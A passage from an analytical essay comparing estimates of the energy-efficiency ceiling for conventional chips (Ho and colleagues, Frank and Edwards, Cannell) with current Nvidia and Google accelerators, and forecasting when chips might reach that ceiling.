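E = Q_S × N_T + C_L × L × N × V²

The first part is the switching energy, which is the energy per transistor switch (Q_S) times the number of switches per operation (N_T). The second is the wiring energy, which is the product of the capacitance per metre (C_L), the average wire length (L), the number of wires charged per operation (N) and the square of the voltage. They left out the factor of ½ because every wire that charges must later discharge. They also left out leakage, which they expect to be negligible in good future transistors if the voltage stays high enough.

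Each term has a range of plausible best values. The midpoints below are geometric means (the square root of the product of the low and high values).

| Term | Low | Midpoint | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q_S (J) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Switches per operation, N_T | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance, C_L (F/m) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Wire length, L (nm) | 12.5 | 49 | 190 |
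| Wires charged per operation, N | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Supply voltage, V (volts) | 0.1 | 0.245 | 0.6 |

Ho and colleagues estimate the energy per switch by starting from the Landauer limit and raising it by one to two orders of magnitude for reliability. Published estimates for switches that dissipate all their energy run from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and Ho and colleagues extend this range slightly upward. The midpoint of their range is 60 times the Landauer limit, close to the 50 times needed for an error rate of one in 10¹⁵.

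*Switches per operation.* A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers needs 16 AND gates (6 transistors each), 8 full adders (28 each) and 4 half adders (12 each), for a total of 368 transistors. Clever design might reduce this to 300. Typically about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in a given cycle, so the minimum is 30 switches. The high value of 3,000 assumes ten times as many transistors, all of them switching. Overhead of this size seems realistic, because the H100 has 80 billion transistors, or 148,000 for each 16-bit operation it does per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them are used for these operations, that is about ten times the 4,800 that a 16-bit multiplier should need.

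The high value for wire capacitance is today's. Replacing the glass-like insulator between wires with empty space would cut capacitance by at most a factor of four, and good low-capacitance insulators tend to be too brittle for manufacturing. Thinner wires have more resistance, which delays signals, and spreading wires further apart makes every path longer. Despite these obstacles, the low value assumes a tenfold improvement.

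*Wire length.* Ho and colleagues estimated wire length from the H100's 700-watt power draw. If all of that power went into charging wires at 1 volt, with a tenth of the transistors active, the average wire per transistor would be about 240 nanometres long. That is five times the 48-nanometre spacing between transistor gates in the most advanced processes. They assume this ratio will hold as the spacing shrinks. Their high value uses a spacing of 38 nanometres, the industry roadmap's projection for 2037. Their low value uses 2.5 nanometres, roughly the smallest width a transistor could have.

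The estimate assumes one wire per switch, the minimum. Its voltages range from 0.1 volts to the roadmap's projection of 0.6 volts. The lower bound includes the 0.2-volt results but excludes 36 millivolts.

The midpoints give

switching: 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ × 300 ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J

wires: 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ × 49 × 10⁻⁹ × 300 × 0.06 ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J

Together that is about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, or 10¹⁶ FLOP/J, with the energy split almost evenly between switching and wiring.

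### Why the simulation gives a lower figure

The published estimate is about half as high, 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. Ho and colleagues obtained it by drawing random values from each range many times and averaging the results on a logarithmic scale. This gives a lower figure because high and low draws do not cancel in a sum. If switching uses a tenth of its midpoint energy and wiring uses ten times its midpoint, wiring alone uses 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, and the total is five times the sum of the midpoints, however little switching uses. Wider ranges lower the average efficiency more. Ho and colleagues also allowed for unknown links between the terms, which further widened the spread for wires.

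The H100 does 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, equivalent to 2.3 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations under the square rule. The estimated ceiling is about 200 times higher. Its spread is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, either way, so the plausible improvement ranges from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold. Even at the central estimate, a 4-bit operation would use about 74,000 times the energy of erasing one bit at the Landauer limit.

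The improvement would have to come from changes to the wires and the voltage. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 charges about 900 wires, each 240 nanometres long, to 1 volt for the equivalent of a 4-bit operation. Moving to the midpoints means three times fewer wires, five times shorter, with a third of the capacitance per metre, which together cut the energy by a factor of about 50. Lowering the voltage to 0.245 volts cuts it by another factor of 17, more than any other single change. The energy used in switching and the effect of averaging then reduce the total gain from 800-fold to 200-fold.

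### How well the model holds up

The model's main weakness is its reliance on low voltage. If the supply stays at 0.6 volts and everything else reaches its midpoint, the energy per operation rises from 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. The model also estimates voltage and leakage separately, although the 60-millivolt rule connects them. At 0.1 volts, the current through a transistor that is switched on can be at most about 46 times the leakage through one that is switched off. Such a circuit would be slow, and its leakage per operation would no longer be negligible. Ho and colleagues list leakage at low voltage among the things a better model should include.

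Noise is a problem at the midpoint too. At 0.245 volts, a wire 49 nanometres long with the assumed capacitance holds only about five electrons' worth of charge. Its voltage fluctuates by √(k_BT/C), or about 37 millivolts, and the threshold between 0 and 1 is only 120 millivolts away. That margin is just over three times the noise, while an error rate of one in 10¹⁵ needs nearly eight. The transistor at the end of the wire adds capacitance, which reduces the fluctuation somewhat, but very short wires still can't run at voltages as low as the model allows.

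The model counts only wires inside the arithmetic unit, but a complete computer also uses energy to fetch data from memory. At 5 pJ per bit, fetching one 4-bit number from external memory takes 20 pJ, as much as about 94,000 operations at the estimated ceiling, so a chip would have to use each number about that many times to keep memory from using more energy than arithmetic. Miller argues that optical connections could carry a bit over distances from one centimetre to ten metres with about 10 fJ, which would reduce the required number of uses to about 190. But the model doesn't include optical links, and the ceiling for a complete system made of ordinary electronics is probably well below 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J.

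The assumption that energy falls with the square of precision works in the opposite direction. It fits the multiplier, but a chip also has to add the products and move data, and the energy for those steps falls roughly in proportion to the number of bits. The H100 does only twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, not four times as many. If the same pattern held down to 4 bits, the H100 would do 5.7 × 10¹² four-bit operations per joule, and the ceiling would be 800 times the H100's efficiency instead of 200 times. For 16-bit work, the square rule gives a ceiling of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J and simple proportion gives 1.2 × 10¹⁵. The improvement factor therefore depends a good deal on the precision at which one compares the chips.

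Finally, Ho and colleagues exclude analog circuits, arithmetic inside the memory array, circuits that recover their energy, and carbon nanotube wires from their estimate. A machine using any of these could exceed the ceiling without contradicting the model.

### The limit on a single logic signal

Frank and Edwards see much less room for improvement, estimating that conventional CMOS had only about a factor of ten left in 2023. The industry roadmap projects a factor of two by 2037, and perhaps another factor of four remains before thermal noise makes transistors unreliable. They expect the energy of a typical logic signal to stop falling by about 2030, at around 0.2 fJ.

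By coincidence, Ho and colleagues' ceiling is also about 0.2 fJ, but for a complete 4-bit operation with hundreds of switches. Frank and Edwards use the roadmap's voltages and dimensions and keep the usual overhead of wiring and connected gates, while Ho and colleagues let all of these approach their physical bounds. The roadmap is the better guide to the next decade, but because it forecasts what manufacturers plan to build, it is less informative about what they could eventually build.

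A minimum signal energy also doesn't account for improvements in how a chip uses its signals. In Frank and Edwards' own comparison, the efficiency of the leading US supercomputer rose about 41,600-fold between 1997 (ASCI Red) and 2022 (Frontier). Better devices contributed a factor of 200 and better architecture a factor of 208. Even if transistors improve only tenfold from here, FLOP/J can rise by more than that if designers keep finding ways to do the same arithmetic with fewer signals.

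### Cannell's argument from wires

The writer Jacob Cannell also proposed a low ceiling in *Brain Efficiency* (2022). He argued that graphics chips were already within one or two orders of magnitude of the limit for conventional computers, and that the human brain was about as close or closer. He concluded from this that hardware as efficient as the brain would have used up most of the available improvement, so a machine could not quickly become far more efficient than a person.

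Cannell bases his estimate for wires on the energy a bit needs to withstand noise, which is about 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) for high reliability and 0.1 electronvolts for low. He treats a wire as a row of tiles about 1 nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron at that energy, and assumes that each tile dissipates one bit's energy as the signal passes. This gives about 100 fJ per bit per millimetre, or 10 fJ with weaker signals and heavy error correction. Real wires on chips use between 10 and 100 fJ per bit per millimetre, which Cannell took as strong support for the model.

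The physicist Steven Byrnes disputed Cannell's tile model in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), pointing out that sending a bit from one place to another has no minimum energy. In a chip, the voltage along a wire 100 micrometres long rises almost everywhere at once, so no chain of tiles copies the bit from one to the next. The loss comes from charging the wire's capacitance. The ordinary formula for that loss, with an ordinary voltage, gives about the same result as Cannell's tiles, so the agreement with real chips does not favour his model.

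Byrnes attributes the high loss to a voltage mismatch. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal on a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to be distinguishable from noise. Since the loss grows with V², running the wire at the transistor's voltage takes nearly six orders of magnitude more energy than necessary. The 0.7-millivolt figure is for a wire that behaves like a cable with an impedance of 50 to 100 ohms; noise is a bigger problem on the very short wires inside an arithmetic unit. Closing the gap would require a tiny voltage converter at each transistor or a different kind of switch, such as a mechanical contact or a transistor that works by quantum tunnelling. Researchers have demonstrated some of these in principle in the laboratory, but Byrnes doubts that they will reach commercial chips soon.

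Byrnes had joined the argument because of a prize contest for checking Cannell's essay. Another entrant offered coaxial cable as a counterexample. A 100-metre cable carrying a 1-watt signal at 5 gigahertz loses about 0.9 watts as heat, but can carry up to 160 billion bits per second. Its loss is therefore 0.05 fJ per bit per millimetre, 1/200 of the lower of Cannell's two figures. The cable is far too thick for a chip, so it is weak evidence of what chip designers can achieve, but it refutes the claim of a physical minimum. The contest's organiser, Gietelink Oldenziel, was at first sympathetic to Cannell but ended up calling the tile model "likely invalid" in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023).

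DaemonicSigil (2023) further objected, in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, that the large energy that protects a bit from noise need not turn into heat, because a suitable circuit could recover most of it. Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which do dissipate it, and agreed that he should have said so more consistently. With that qualification, his ceiling is a claim about engineering that depends on whether designers can lower voltages and shorten wires. Ho and colleagues' central estimate goes beyond his range mainly because they expect designers to do both.

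### Comparing chips with the brain

Cannell's other evidence is the energy budget of the brain. He treats each event at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, as an analog multiplication. Eight-bit precision would need about 100,000 charge carriers at 0.1 electronvolts or less each, for a total of roughly 6,000 electronvolts. By his estimate, the brain's synapses would need at least 0.1 to 1 watt, and its wiring about the same. He puts the brain's actual use at around 10 watts, which would be within about a factor of ten of the minimum.

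DaemonicSigil objects that a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers needs only 0.32 electronvolts at the Landauer limit. That is physically correct, but ordinary circuits can't reach it. Ho and colleagues' ceiling, converted to 8 bits, is about 0.85 fJ, or 5,300 electronvolts. Cannell's figure for a synapse is therefore close to what a very good conventional chip might achieve, even though his model of wires is wrong.

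Frank and Edwards make a similar comparison. They divide the brain's 20 watts by an estimated 700 trillion synapse firings per second to get 28.6 fJ per firing. They put an 8-bit operation on an H100 at 253 fJ, which would make the chip only eight or nine times less efficient. But the 700 watts and 3.96 × 10¹⁵ operations per second that they list give 177 fJ, and that speed counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Excluding the skipped multiplications raises the figure to about 350 fJ, or 12 times the brain's. A chip at Ho and colleagues' ceiling would use about a thirtieth as much energy per operation as the brain uses per firing.

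All of this assumes that one synapse firing equals one 8-bit operation, which nobody has established. A commenter on Gietelink Oldenziel's post argues that FLOP/s and "synaptic operations" are not comparable, because only FLOP/s has an exact meaning in computer engineering. Much of the brain's energy also goes to something other than arithmetic. Katti and colleagues cite an estimate that the grey matter of the cortex uses 1.67 watts for communication and only about 0.05 watts for computation. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert says he expects the machinery that carries a signal along a neuron to be very far from the theoretical limits. The brain achieves human intelligence on 20 watts, but that is weak evidence for where the limit on chips lies.

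### The floor of 100 femtojoules

Researchers who work on brain-inspired chips often quote a higher minimum energy for ordinary electronics. Katti and colleagues put it at about 100 fJ per operation, which they describe as the typical estimate, and cite Ho and colleagues as one of two sources. But Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 3.4 fJ at 16 bits and 0.2 fJ at 4 bits, which is about 30 and 500 times lower. Katti and colleagues also do not state a bit precision for the 100 fJ, so it cannot serve as a physical limit. An energy of 100 fJ per operation is equivalent to 10¹³ FLOP/J, the efficiency that Forethought gives for chips that already existed in 2025.

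The four ceilings differ so much largely because they measure different things. The evidence best supports a further 10- to 200-fold improvement over the H100 for arithmetic on conventional chips. Reaching the upper end would require supply voltages of about 0.25 volts and keeping nearly all data next to the circuits that use it.

| Estimate | What it counts | Floor | Improvement left |
|---|---|---|---|
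| Ho and colleagues | A 4-bit operation, with only the wires inside the arithmetic unit | 0.2 fJ | About 200-fold from the H100 (40 to 1,000) |
| Frank and Edwards | One logic signal, with the usual wiring and connected gates | 0.2 fJ | About 10-fold from 2023 |
| Cannell | A chip with the same logic, speed and error rate | 10 to 100 fJ per bit per mm of wire | 10- to 100-fold from 2021 |
| Katti and colleagues | An operation of unstated precision | 100 fJ | 7-fold from the H100 at 16 bits, under 2-fold from its advertised 8-bit peak |

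## How fast chips are still improving

If conventional chips can become 200 times more efficient than the H100, and keep improving at the recent pace of about 40 percent a year, they will reach that ceiling about 16 years after 2023. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs had doubled about every two years. The most efficient chip at 16 bits was then Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP/J, about 50 percent more than the H100. In 2026, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still put the improvement at roughly 40 percent a year. These are peak figures, since Epoch AI takes most chips' speeds from the manufacturers' data sheets.

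The average rate of improvement includes gains from better manufacturing, lower numerical precision and circuits built specifically for matrix arithmetic. Manufacturing gains have slowed and precision cannot fall much further, so chips may improve more slowly than this average in the years ahead.

### Density, memory cells and the roadmap

Manufacturers are still fitting more logic into each square millimetre, but the gains have shrunk. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* revisits an optimistic essay on chip scaling that its pseudonymous author, Veedrac, published in late 2021. Between the two essays, TSMC, which makes most advanced chips, introduced its 3-nanometre process and a revision of it. Together they made the densest chips only about 35 percent denser. If density had doubled every two years, it would have quadrupled.

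SRAM, the memory on the chip, has improved less. Its cell is the same size in TSMC's revised 3-nanometre process as in the 5-nanometre process before it. TSMC and Intel promise 38 megabits per square millimetre in their next processes, just under 20 percent more. DRAM, the separate main memory, doubles in density only about once a decade.

Larger on-chip memories save energy by avoiding fetches from DRAM. Google's newest chip for running models has 384 megabytes of SRAM, three times as much as the previous generation (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*). At the density of the 5-nanometre process, the memory cells alone would cover nearly 100 square millimetres. If the multipliers shrink and the memory cells don't, memory takes up a growing share of the chip, and the wires between the two hardly get shorter.

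The industry roadmap has slipped as well. In 2021 it projected that the half-pitch, which is half the spacing between neighbouring parallel lines on a chip, would reach 8 nanometres in 2028. It now projects 2033, a five-year slip in four years. The roadmap attributes part of the delay to designers finding other ways to save space. For example, moving the power-supply wires to the back of the chip makes each cell smaller without shrinking any of its parts. Veedrac leaves open whether scaling has reached a plateau or the industry has taken easier gains first, but thinks the density figures favour the view that Moore's law is in trouble. Smaller cells save energy by shortening the signal wires, but they don't reduce the supply voltage, and lowering it accounts for the largest single part of the 200-fold improvement.

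Chipmakers are replacing the FinFET with a transistor whose gate surrounds the channel on all sides. After that comes the CFET, which stacks the two kinds of transistor in a logic gate one on top of the other. Researchers at imec, a Belgian chip research centre, and their colleagues say the CFET is probably the last silicon transistor that can keep shrinking, and they consider carbon nanotubes and two-dimensional materials unproven as successors (Brunion, Kunhi Purayil and colleagues, 2025, *CMOS 2.0*).

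Brunion and colleagues propose bonding several layers of circuits together and tailoring each layer to one job. On today's chips, a few signal paths have to be fast, and designers size the transistors for those paths. Most other gates then have wider transistors than they need, which adds capacitance and wastes energy at every switch. With separate layers, the fast paths could have large transistors and everything else small ones. But stacked layers produce more heat per square millimetre, which the researchers acknowledge could limit the approach.

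### The newest chips at equal precision

Nvidia says its newest accelerator, Rubin, does 35 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 4 bits, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ at 8 bits and 4 × 10¹⁵ at 16 bits. These are "dense" figures, which count only operations that the chip performs. Nvidia also advertises 50 × 10¹⁵ at 4 bits, which includes multiplications that the chip skips.

The power rating is less certain. In its June 2026 data sheet, Nvidia assumes 1,800 watts per Rubin chip when comparing it with older systems. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports that Nvidia raised the rating from 1,800 to 2,300 watts to allow higher clock speeds and memory bandwidth. The table shows both figures.

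The table lists the version of Blackwell, the generation between the H100 and Rubin, that Nvidia uses in its GB200 systems. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* puts Rubin's 4-bit training speed at 3.5 times Blackwell's, which makes Blackwell's speed 10 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Blackwell's speed halves with each doubling of precision. Andy Sun, who compares Nvidia's systems on a personal web page, lists Blackwell's power as up to 1,200 watts.

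| Chip | Power (W) | 16-bit (10¹² FLOP/J) | 8-bit (10¹² FLOP/J) | 4-bit (10¹² FLOP/J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 700 | 1.4 | 2.8 | no 4-bit circuits |
| Blackwell GB200 (2024) | 1,200 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Rubin (2026), lower rating | 1,800 | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19 |
| Rubin (2026), higher rating | 2,300 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15 |
| Rubin, share of a whole 100-megawatt site | 2,500 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 14 |

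At 16 bits, energy efficiency has almost stopped improving. Rubin is at best 7 percent more efficient than Blackwell and about as efficient as Meta's chip was in 2024. At the higher power rating, it is less efficient than both. At 8 bits, Rubin is 2.7 to 3.4 times as efficient as the H100, a gain of 28 to 36 percent per year over four years, which is slightly below Epoch AI's trend. The gain exceeds the trend only if Rubin at 4 bits is compared with the H100 at 8 bits, which makes Rubin 5.4 to 6.9 times as efficient.

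The last row comes from Nvidia's specification for a complete data centre, which fits 40,000 Rubin chips into 100 megawatts. That is 2,500 watts per chip, which must also cover the ordinary processors, the network and the cooling. If every chip drew 2,300 watts, the chips alone would take 92 megawatts, so Nvidia seems to assume that they don't all draw full power at once. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects its power management to fit up to 40 percent more chips under the same power limit. The site figures combine peak speed with less than peak power, so a real site would probably achieve less.

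Google does not publish wattages for its chips, so outsiders cannot calculate their FLOP/J. Gupta and Mugazambi say only that the two eighth-generation TPUs deliver up to twice the performance per watt of the previous generation, Ironwood. It is unclear how much of this gain would remain if the generations were compared at equal precision, and the amount may differ between the two chips.

The TPU 8t, a chip for training, does 12.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 4 bits. Its 4-bit circuits double its speed, so it does about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ at 8 bits. Ironwood does about 4.6 × 10¹⁵, based on the 42.5 × 10¹⁸ that Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* gives for a group of 9,216 chips. If Google compared the new chip at 4 bits with the old one at 8, the lower precision alone would explain the doubling. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) links the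 gain to training methods that mix precisions, because some parts of the calculation do not work at 4 bits.

Lower precision explains less of the speedup in the TPU 8i, which runs finished models. Google lists 10.1 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 4 bits. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* gives an 8-bit speed for a group of 1,152 chips that works out to the same speed per chip. If both sources state the precision correctly, the chip is no faster at 4 bits than at 8, and it is more than twice as fast as Ironwood at the same precision.

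Speed per chip isn't enough to compare efficiency without the missing wattages, because a chip with a third of the speed is just as efficient if it draws a third of the power. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* compares the 8t's 12.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 35 × 10¹⁵ for Rubin and 40 × 10¹⁵ for AMD's MI455X.

### Where the gains came from

Rubin's own specifications show how much designers can gain without better manufacturing, because every row below describes the same piece of silicon.

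| Arithmetic on one Rubin chip | Operations per second (10¹²) | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, general-purpose circuits | 130 | |
| 32-bit numbers rounded to 19 bits, matrix circuits | 2,000 | 15× |
| 16-bit, matrix circuits | 4,000 | 2× |
| 8-bit, matrix circuits | 17,500 | 4.4× |
| 4-bit, matrix circuits | 35,000 | 2× |

From top to bottom, the speed rises 270-fold. The first step is the largest, at 15-fold, and comes mostly from specialisation. A general-purpose circuit needs an instruction for every few operations, while a matrix circuit, like the grid in Google's TPU, does a whole block of operations per instruction. Rounding also helps, so the circuits account for only part of the 15-fold gain. Nvidia also lists 400 × 10¹² operations per second for 32-bit matrix arithmetic that the chip builds up from several less precise multiplications. Even with that extra work,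 the matrix circuits are three times as fast as the general-purpose ones.

Most of that first step is history, since Nvidia has included matrix circuits in its AI chips since 2017. The more recent gains can be estimated by comparing the H100 at 8 bits with Rubin at 4 bits. At 1,800 watts, the total gain of 6.9 times splits into three factors:

- *Gains shared by all precisions:* 1.6 times, the improvement at 16 bits. Better manufacturing should help every format, so this is a rough upper limit on its contribution.
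- *More and better 8-bit circuits:* 2.2 times. This is what remains of the 3.4-fold improvement at 8 bits after dividing by 1.6.
- *Going from 8 bits to 4:* 2 times.

On a logarithmic scale, manufacturing accounts for less than a quarter of the gain. At 2,300 watts, the manufacturing factor drops to 1.2, or about an eighth of the gain. The estimate is rough because the designer decides how many circuits of each kind to include. Nvidia gave Rubin comparatively few 16-bit circuits, and the chip may not draw its full power when it uses only those. If so, it is more efficient at 16 bits than the table indicates, and manufacturing accounts for more of the gain.

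Nvidia's treatment of whole numbers is an extreme case of the same choice. Rubin does only 250 × 10¹² operations per second on 8-bit integers, which is about an eighth of what an H100 does and a seventieth of Rubin's own speed on 8-bit floating-point numbers. Speed on 8-bit integers is therefore a misleading measure of how much chips have improved.

### Why precision nearly ends at 4 bits

A 4-bit number has only 16 possible patterns. In the floating-point version that Nvidia uses, these stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the same values with a minus sign. Such a coarse scale works because each group of 16 numbers shares a scaling factor, which stretches or shrinks the scale to fit them. The factor takes 8 bits, so each number takes up 4.5 bits on average. Going down to 3-bit numbers would reduce this to 3.5 bits, which would cut memory traffic by 22 percent but halve the number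 of patterns to eight.

Each step also saves less on arithmetic, because a chip has to add up thousands of products as well as multiply, and the running total needs many more bits than the numbers that go into it. The total of a thousand products needs about ten more bits than a single product. The table gives the combined transistor count for a simple integer multiplier, using the design from the estimate of the CMOS ceiling, and a 32-bit adder for the total.

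| Precision | Multiplier | 32-bit adder | Total | Saving from the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,824 | 896 | 2,720 | |
| 4-bit | 368 | 896 | 1,264 | 2.2× |
| 2-bit | 48 | 896 | 944 | 1.3× |

Going from 8 bits to 4 makes the multiplier five times smaller but the whole circuit only 2.2 times smaller, which is close to the factor of two that both Nvidia and Google report. Going from 4 bits to 2 would save only about a quarter of the transistors, because the adder already makes up most of the circuit. Designers can use narrower adders for very small numbers, so the true saving would be somewhat larger, but still less than the saving from 8 bits to 4.

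The model also becomes less accurate. Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who developed widely used methods for running models at low precision, tested models with different numbers of bits and found that 4-bit models generally did best for a fixed amount of memory. Using fewer bits per number leaves room for more numbers, but below 4 bits the loss of accuracy outweighed that benefit. He argues that any further change in number formats will either save memory and make computing less efficient, or do the reverse.

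Nvidia's plans are consistent with this. According to ServeTheHome, the company described a progression from 8-bit numbers in 2023 to 4-bit numbers and then, in 2026, to sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by values close to zero. Its Rubin chip can drop two of every four values, which could at most double its speed, but Nvidia advertises a 1.4-fold gain, from 35 × 10¹⁵ to 50 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Sparsity is also limited because skipping more values would again risk accuracy.

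### Years to the ceiling

If efficiency grows by a fraction r each year, an improvement by a factor G takes

t = ln G / ln(1 + r)

years. For G = 200 and r = 0.4, that is 5.30/0.336, or about 16 years. The table gives the result for other ceilings and other rates. The lowest rate, 12 percent, is how fast 16-bit efficiency improved from the H100 to Rubin at 1,800 watts.

| Improvement per year | Doubling time | 50-fold | 200-fold | 1,000-fold |
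|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.1 years | 12 years | 16 years | 21 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 15 years | 20 years | 26 years |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 21 years | 29 years | 38 years |
| 12% | 6.1 years | 35 years | 47 years | 61 years |

The date when chips reach their ceiling depends more on the rate of improvement than on the ceiling itself. At 40 percent a year, raising the ceiling from a 200-fold gain to a 1,000-fold gain adds only five years. Halving the rate to 20 percent delays a 200-fold gain by 13 years, from 2039 to 2052. A much lower ceiling would still bring the date forward. Frank and Edwards' tenfold improvement would take less than seven years at 40 percent, which agrees with their expectation that the energy of a logic signal will stop falling around 2030.

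The starting point for the 200-fold figure is also too high. It assumes that the H100 can do 2.3 × 10¹³ four-bit operations per joule, a number calculated with the square rule, but the H100 has no 4-bit circuits. Rubin has them and reaches only 1.5 to 1.9 × 10¹³. The ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J is therefore still 240 to 310 times higher than the efficiency of real hardware in late 2026. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, chips would reach the ceiling around 2043.

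Simple proportion put the ceiling at 800 times the H100's efficiency. An 800-fold gain takes 20 years at 40 percent a year, so counting from 2023 also gives 2043. The square rule therefore overstates how close the H100 is to the ceiling, and 2043 is a better estimate than 2039 if the 40 percent trend continues.

Chips probably won't keep improving at the current rate. The step from 8 bits to 4 doubled efficiency once, and no comparable step remains. If manufacturing were the only source of improvement left, efficiency might grow by about 12 percent a year, and even that depends on a roadmap that keeps being delayed. Designers may well find other savings, as they did at 8 bits, so 20 to 30 percent a year seems a reasonable guess. At that rate, starting from Rubin, chips would reach the ceiling between about 2047 and 2058. Progress would also slow as they approached it, because designers would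 make the easiest savings first.

### Cannell's forecast for 2028

In late 2021, Jacob Cannell gave a 65 percent chance that standard GPUs and TPUs would do about 10 times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10 percent chance that they would do about 100 times as many. He expected roughly a factor of two from manufacturing and a factor of five from better circuits for low-precision matrix arithmetic.

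Veedrac had been more pessimistic. In the retrospective four years later, Veedrac used Anthropic's model Claude to estimate growth of about 2.9 times, both at 16 bits and for 8-bit integers, and projected roughly 8 times by 2028. The projection looks slightly high, because 2.9 times in four years is 30 percent a year, or 6.4 times over the seven years to 2028.

Rubin now allows a better check of Cannell's forecast. The leading chip when Cannell made it was Nvidia's A100, which used 400 watts to do 312 × 10¹² operations per second at 16 bits, or twice as many at 8 bits.

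| From the A100 to Rubin | At 1,800 W | At 2,300 W |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit to 16-bit | 2.8× | 2.2× |
| 8-bit to 8-bit | 6.2× | 4.9× |
| 8-bit to 4-bit | 12× | 9.8× |

If a 4-bit operation counts as much as an 8-bit one, the tenfold improvement Cannell forecast has arrived about two years early. This reading has some support, since he expected most of the gain to come from low-precision circuits. At a constant 8 bits, efficiency would have to grow 27 to 43 percent a year until the end of 2028 to meet the forecast, which is possible but not certain. At 16 bits, the forecast will almost surely fail. A 100-fold improvement is out of reach in any format, because even the most favourable comparison would need a further eightfold gain in two years.

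### Have GPUs stopped improving?

In December 2025, Dettmers took a much more pessimistic view in the essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, arguing that GPUs would no longer improve meaningfully. He said their performance per dollar had peaked around 2018, and all later improvements had come from features that manufacturers could add only once: 16-bit numbers, matrix circuits, faster memory, hardware for moving blocks of data, then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He expected improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027 as well. He gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years", because each further step in AI needs exponentially more resources and better chips would no longer provide them.

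His physical argument is about the resources needed to move data, which he estimates grow with the square of the distance. The delay along a plain wire does grow that way, but the energy grows only in proportion to the length. His general point holds either way, since a manufacturer could put far more multipliers on a chip than its memory could supply with numbers.

A week later, Dan Fu of Together AI, a company that runs AI models for customers, replied that developers use existing chips poorly. According to Together AI's summary of his argument, *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), large training runs such as DeepSeek-V3's reach only about 20 percent of the chips' peak speed, and finished models often run at less than 10 percent. Fu also pointed out that the models of 2025 had been trained on older hardware and that developers had barely begun to train at 4 bits.

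The claim that GPUs have stopped improving is false if taken literally, since Rubin does 1.8 to 2.3 times as many 4-bit operations per joule as Blackwell. The gain is the same at 8 bits, so it does not come from using fewer bits. The claim about 2018 is contradicted by prices. Epoch AI measures performance in bit-operations, which are the speed multiplied by the number of bits, so a chip does not score higher by doing twice as many operations at half the precision. On this measure, performance per dollar grew 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell. Nvidia's GB300, a later version of Blackwell, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016.

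Dettmers looks right on two narrower points. Efficiency at 16 bits has hardly moved since Blackwell, and Nvidia has turned from fewer bits to sparsity. Memory bandwidth is also falling further behind computing speed. Nvidia's October 2026 specifications list Rubin's memory bandwidth as 19.2 × 10¹² bytes per second, down from 22 × 10¹² in the June data sheet. To keep all its 4-bit multipliers in use, Rubin must do about 900 operations for every number it fetches from memory, compared with about 590 for an H100 working at 8 bits. Generating text for a few users at a time involves far fewer operations per number, which helps explain the low utilisation that Fu describes.

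Better utilisation can speed up training, but only to a limited extent. Going from 20 percent to a perfect 100 percent would make training five times as fast, equivalent to about five years of progress at 40 percent a year. Reaching a more realistic 60 percent would be equivalent to three years. The energy saving would be smaller than the speedup, because a chip draws less power when it is waiting for data than when it is busy. Developers can also make this gain only once, much like the gains from the hardware features that Dettmers lists, and it does not raise the physical limit.

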